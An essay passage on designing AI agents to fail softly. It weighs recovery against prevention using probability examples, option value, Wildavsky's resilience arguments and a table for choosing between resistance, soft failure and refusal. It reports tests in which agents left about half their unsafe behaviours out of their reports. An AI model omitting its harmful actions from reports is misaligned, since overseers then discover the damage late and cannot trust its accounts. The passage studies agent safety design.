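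A small test that records no disasters can still miss a rare fault, as in the staged rollout. If an agent completes 26 tasks five times each without a disaster, developers can rule out only disaster rates above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, even if the runs are independent. Few developers can run enough realistic tests for every new version, so most also have to examine which irreversible actions the agent's permissions allow.

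## The argument for designing for recovery, and its objections

Developers who can't rule out rare disasters by testing have to divide a limited budget between preventing failures and limiting their damage. The argument for giving more of it to recovery has five steps:

1. Designers can't list every novel condition an agent will meet.
2. Protection against the listed conditions leaves the agent open to the others, and may make it more exposed to them.
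3. So the agent will sometimes fail.
4. The harm from a failure depends on whether it is bounded, whether somebody notices it and whether somebody can reverse it.
5. So designers should move effort from preventing failures to softening them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before deployment, so they recommend preparing to limit the harm. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contrasts this approach with "the false comfort of prediction". But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some of the measures they recommend could backfire. Competition and open model releases would make society more resilient if AI is an ordinary technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

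### Failures nobody listed

An agent may cope with a condition its designer didn't list, as GPT-5.4-mini did with the re-encoded log files in Singh and colleagues' tests. If more capable models do this more often, gaps in the designer's list matter less.

The best reply is that people use an agent more when it improves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If a new model fails in one task in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, but people give it twenty times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. An agent's skill also doesn't determine whether it has permission to unlock a directory.

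Protection against listed conditions, such as spare computing capacity, often helps with unlisted ones too. It can also make a system more vulnerable to them, as in Carlson and Doyle's optimised forest, but this isn't a general rule. The argument for designing for recovery depends only on the weaker claim that some conditions remain uncovered.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. They adapt a theorem about environments with at least three states and two steps. In any such environment, one can construct a mistaken model of the world under which the plan that looks best is disastrous in reality.

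They also derive a lower bound on the damage. Suppose an agent misjudges the value of its own plan by at least 10 units and the value of the truly best plan by at most 2, and its own plan looks at most 3 units better. Its plan is then at least $10 - (3 + 2) = 5$ units worse than the best one. But this result assumes that the agent has badly misjudged its plan. The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, not that every agent makes them.

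The number of tasks is a stronger reason to expect failures. If an agent fails at one task in a million and handles 100,000 tasks a day, it has about a 95% chance of failing at least once within 30 days. Still, designers can rule out particular failures. An agent without access to the backups can't delete them, however many tasks it handles.

### Irreversible, hidden and provoked failures

Some losses cannot be undone, such as the publication of a secret or the deletion of a file's only copy. Designers have to prevent these failures rather than soften them, which is consistent with the claim that harm depends on reversibility.

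Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Its own model, Claude, classified the calls from limited context, and some may have been simulations. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions.

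Other failures are reversible only for a while. In Jha and colleagues' tests, agents left about half of their unsafe behaviours out of their reports, so people may discover the damage late. Claude Code saves copies of the files it edits, but by default it deletes them about 30 days after a session last saved one, according to Anthropic's documentation. Suppose people take 20 days on average to notice a harmful edit, with exponentially distributed delays. They would then notice $e^{-30/20}$, or 22%, of harmful edits only after the copies were deleted. Keeping the copies for 60 days would reduce this to 5%. Designers can therefore improve recovery without predicting what will go wrong, either by keeping copies longer or by having an independent program look for damage sooner.

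An attacker can also trigger a fallback on purpose. Suppose the coding agent stops and asks a person whenever a file looks suspicious. An attacker can then halt its work by uploading 1,000 suspicious files. The attacker may even want to exploit the fallback itself, for example if the agent hands over to a simple backup program that doesn't check who sent a request.

The reply is that an attacker who can only make an agent stop usually does less damage than one who can make it act. Designers can reduce the damage from forced stops by pausing only the affected task and limiting how many alarms one source can raise. But this works only if the fallback itself withstands attack, so failing safely still depends on some robustness.

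### Where the next month of work should go

Even if failures are certain to occur and recovery limits their harm, designers shouldn't necessarily put less work into prevention. That depends on whether another month of work on prevention would reduce harm more than another month on recovery.

Suppose an agent fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and each failure causes a loss of 100. Five of the failures come from conditions its designers listed in advance, and five come from unlisted conditions. The expected loss is 1 per task. A month spent on prevention halves the number of listed failures and reduces the expected loss to 0.75. A month spent on better recovery halves the loss from every failure and reduces the expected loss to 0.5. This is the strongest form of the argument, because recovery also helps with failures that nobody foresaw.

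The result depends on the numbers. If nine of the ten failures come from listed conditions and better recovery cuts the damage from each failure by only 20%, prevention reduces the loss to 0.55 and recovery only to 0.8. Ignorance doesn't automatically favour resilience either. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compared resilience with conventional risk analysis for such threats and found the two about equally suitable.

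Easy recovery may also encourage people to take more risks. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* advertises that saved copies let users pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Salesforce similarly advises developers to be more confident in using auto-approve, a mode in which the agent acts without asking each time, because they can always roll back.

Suppose an undo function cuts the loss per ordinary failure from 100 to 10, but one failure in 100 is irreversible and causes a loss of 5,000 with or without the function. If the agent fails in 1% of its tasks, the function reduces the expected loss per task from 1.49 to 0.60. If users then choose riskier tasks and the failure rate rises to 5%, the expected loss is 3.0, about twice what it was without the function.

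An undo function is partly meant to allow bolder use, though, and the harder tasks may be worth more than the extra loss. Users may also supervise differently rather than less. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when needed, or more may be going wrong. The data don't show how much of the change is due to the undo function.

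In the example, irreversible failures account for 2.5 of the expected loss of 3.0. Designers can therefore keep most of the benefit by not relaxing the rules for irreversible actions when other actions become easier to undo.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for recovery long before AI agents. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that learning from errors usually makes people safer. The book calls prevention "anticipation" and contrasts it with resilience. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of this and other books on risk, explains when Wildavsky prefers each. Anticipation is better only if people can predict the change and also know what to do about it. The entries below apply this to the coding agent:

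| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **They can predict the change** | Anticipation: the disk fills up at the end of every month | Mostly resilience: an update is due, but nobody knows which tools it will break |
| **They can't predict the change** | Mostly resilience: a server may fail at any time, and the team has a spare | Mostly resilience: the agent meets a kind of lock that nobody has seen before |

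Prevention can do harm when people know too little, because it uses up resources they may need later. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) argues that guarding against every conceivable risk would be so expensive that small organisations couldn't compete. The few large ones left would respond to a surprise in the same way, so their mistakes would affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar concern about AI. If many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as worms did with computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

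Wildavsky didn't want to leave everything to resilience, because that would overload people's capacity to respond. The letter suggests guarding against the most likely or most dangerous events and dealing with the rest as they occur. For energy, this meant using several sources, so that a problem with one wouldn't stop the whole supply.

The book also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Short quotes the book's advice to sample the unknown "in small doses". A staged rollout does this with software, and like a floodway, it raises the question of who bears the planned losses. Backups help only if they fail independently of what they replace, and the Ariane 5 rocket's backup computer did not.

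Short objects that Wildavsky counts total benefits and harms but says little about who receives them. Some damage may also build up until it passes a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, as in the lake model. Another objection, particularly relevant to agents, is that learning from errors depends on earlier investment in finding them. People discovered many hazards through scientific study and careful monitoring, and governments helped by anticipating problems. Similarly, people can learn from an agent's mistake only if there are logs that would reveal it.

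### The price of keeping a choice open

Wildavsky's two conditions leave out whether people can reverse a decision. Economists have a way to put a price on this. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a model in which somebody chooses whether to preserve or develop a piece of land now, and again later. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model and gives the value of being able to choose after learning more:

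$$\text{option value} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_{\text{keep}}, B_{\text{develop}}\}\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{keep}}],\, \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{develop}}]\big\}$$

Here $B$ is the benefit of each choice in the second period. The first term is the average result of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the original choice.

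Suppose the coding agent can delete an old archive, which would free storage worth 10 this month and 10 next month. There is a 30% chance that an auditor will ask for the archive next month. If that happens, having the archive is worth 60; otherwise it is worth nothing.

| Choice today | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the archive for good | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Keep it for both months, whatever happens | 0.3 × 60 = 18 |
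| Keep it and decide next month | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 |

If the team ignores what it will learn, it compares 20 with 18 and deletes the archive. If it waits, it can keep the archive when the auditor asks for it and delete it otherwise. Waiting is worth 25, so the option value is 25 − 18 = 7. Since deleting now is worth 20, the team should accept up to 5 in additional costs to keep the choice open.

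The agent could do even better by making the deletion reversible. If it first copies the archive to a cheap offline disk, the team gets the storage this month and can still decide next month. The expected value is then 35 before the cost of the copy, so copying is better than waiting if it costs less than 10.

The 30% probability is a guess, and such guesses are poor in novel situations. But the less an agent loses by keeping a choice open, the less the exact probability matters. Waiting is better than permanently deleting the archive if the chance of an audit is above 20%, and making an offline copy, at a loss of 1, is better than permanent deletion if the chance is above 2%.

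Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* emphasises that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In the example, the team should delete the archive today if it won't know any more next month. An agent that pauses at a locked directory likewise gains little unless it asks somebody about the lock.

Delay can itself cause irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows lasting damage to build up. Evidence on the size of option value is also mixed. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what they would pay on average.

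### Systems that improve through stress

Some researchers want AI systems to do more than recover. The writer Nassim Taleb coined "antifragile" for things that get better when exposed to shocks, and Jin and Lee argue that AI safety should adopt this as a goal. Jin and Lee describe resilience as a return to the earlier state, which is narrower than the definition used here. Their goal is closer to Woods's sustained adaptability, because they want developers to keep finding new weaknesses and revising their understanding of the world.

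They measure progress by the gap $\Delta(t)$ between the value of the best possible policy and that of the policy in use at time $t$. The average gap up to time $T$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(t).$$

They call a system antifragile if this average falls over time and fragile if it rises. They think few systems stay in between, because threats change and small weaknesses accumulate.

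Under this definition, a system can count as antifragile while it is getting worse. If the gaps in four successive periods are 10, 2, 3 and 4, the running averages are 10, 6, 5 and 4.75, so the average keeps falling even though the gap has grown since the second period. The average could also fall for reasons unrelated to stress, such as more ordinary training. To show that stress helped, developers would need to compare the system with a similar one that wasn't exposed to it.

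A more serious problem is that a system can learn from failure only if it and the people around it survive the failure. Suppose an agent has to fail ten times to learn how to handle a new condition. If each failure has a 10% chance of being irreparable, the chance of getting through all ten is 35%. Lowering the risk per failure to 1% raises that chance to 90%. The formula doesn't account for this risk because it calculates every policy's value from the same starting conditions, as if the world were reset after each failure.

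Such losses are often easy to overlook in natural examples of antifragility. Jin and Lee mention bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, but the population becomes resistant because the non-resistant bacteria die. Similarly, a group of agents can improve after one of them deletes a customer's files, but the customer has still lost the files.

Jin and Lee want robustness as a safety net. They propose causing failures in simulations, isolated test environments and small rollouts, and do not recommend reckless experiments. They also accept that preventing every rare disaster is unrealistic, and they say that designing methods that steadily shrink the gap is an open problem.

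Singh and colleagues' training on altered tasks suggests that agents can learn from contained failures. Simulation can expose an agent to more conditions, but only those that its designers, or the programs they use, can generate, so the agent will still meet some that it hasn't trained on.

### Choosing between resistance, soft failure and refusal

For any action, the options are soft failure, resistance (preventing the failure), and refusal (leaving the action to a person). The best choice depends on whether people can undo the harm, whether they will notice it in time (before it spreads or the chance to undo it expires), whether many agents would fail together, and how well people understand the disturbance.

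| Can people undo the harm? | Will they notice in time? | Would many agents fail together? | Is the disturbance well known? | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Either | Soft failure |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Resistance, with soft failure as a backup |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Soft failure, with a limit on how many agents act at once |
| Yes | No | Either | Yes | Resistance |
| Yes | No | Either | No | Refusal until detection improves |
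| No | Either | Either | Yes | Resistance |
| No | Either | Either | No | Refusal |

These strategies apply only to actions the agent has permission to take. Refusing also makes sense only if a person can take over and waiting does less harm than acting.

When Claude Code changes a file with its own editing tool, the user can usually restore the earlier version. If the user reviews the work and the file belongs to one project, soft failure is the right strategy even for unfamiliar problems. The same change can be much harder to undo if the agent makes it another way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the undo function doesn't track files changed by shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the operating system. It also usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts.

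An agent should resist or refuse a change that its undo function can't reverse, unless a separate system keeps a copy of the original. For example, unlocking a directory usually takes a shell command, so the undo function wouldn't restore the lock. If the agent doesn't know why somebody locked the directory, it should report the problem and wait.

When an agent makes a payment, a lost confirmation is a well-known disturbance, which the agent can resist by attaching the same idempotency key to every attempt. But money sent to a fraudster probably won't come back, so the agent should refuse to pay an invoice with new bank details until a person has confirmed them with the supplier.

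A company can recover from a mistaken small payment to a familiar supplier if the supplier gives refunds and somebody checks the account. But a spending limit on each agent doesn't cap the total loss when many agents make the same mistake. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and each lets it pay €500 without approval, one convincing fake invoice sent to all of them could cost them €500,000 in total. The agent's provider would also need to limit the total that all its customers' agents can pay to any new account.

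An agent that reroutes electricity can usually switch a line back on, but it can't undo a blackout. If one line fails, others carry its load and may fail too, faster than a person can respond. The loss of a single line is a well-known disturbance that engineers can simulate, so the agent should resist it by taking only actions that keep the simulated grid stable even if another line fails.

If the measurements contradict each other, the simulation may be wrong too, so the agent should refuse to act alone. Tjhay and colleagues used a trained attacker to show how much damage false measurements can do. Copies of one agent in neighbouring control rooms might also make the same mistake, so one copy shouldn't check another's decision.

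Refusing isn't safe by itself here, because an overloaded line stays overloaded while the agent waits. So operators need a way to reduce the load without the agent, such as briefly disconnecting some customers in an order agreed beforehand.
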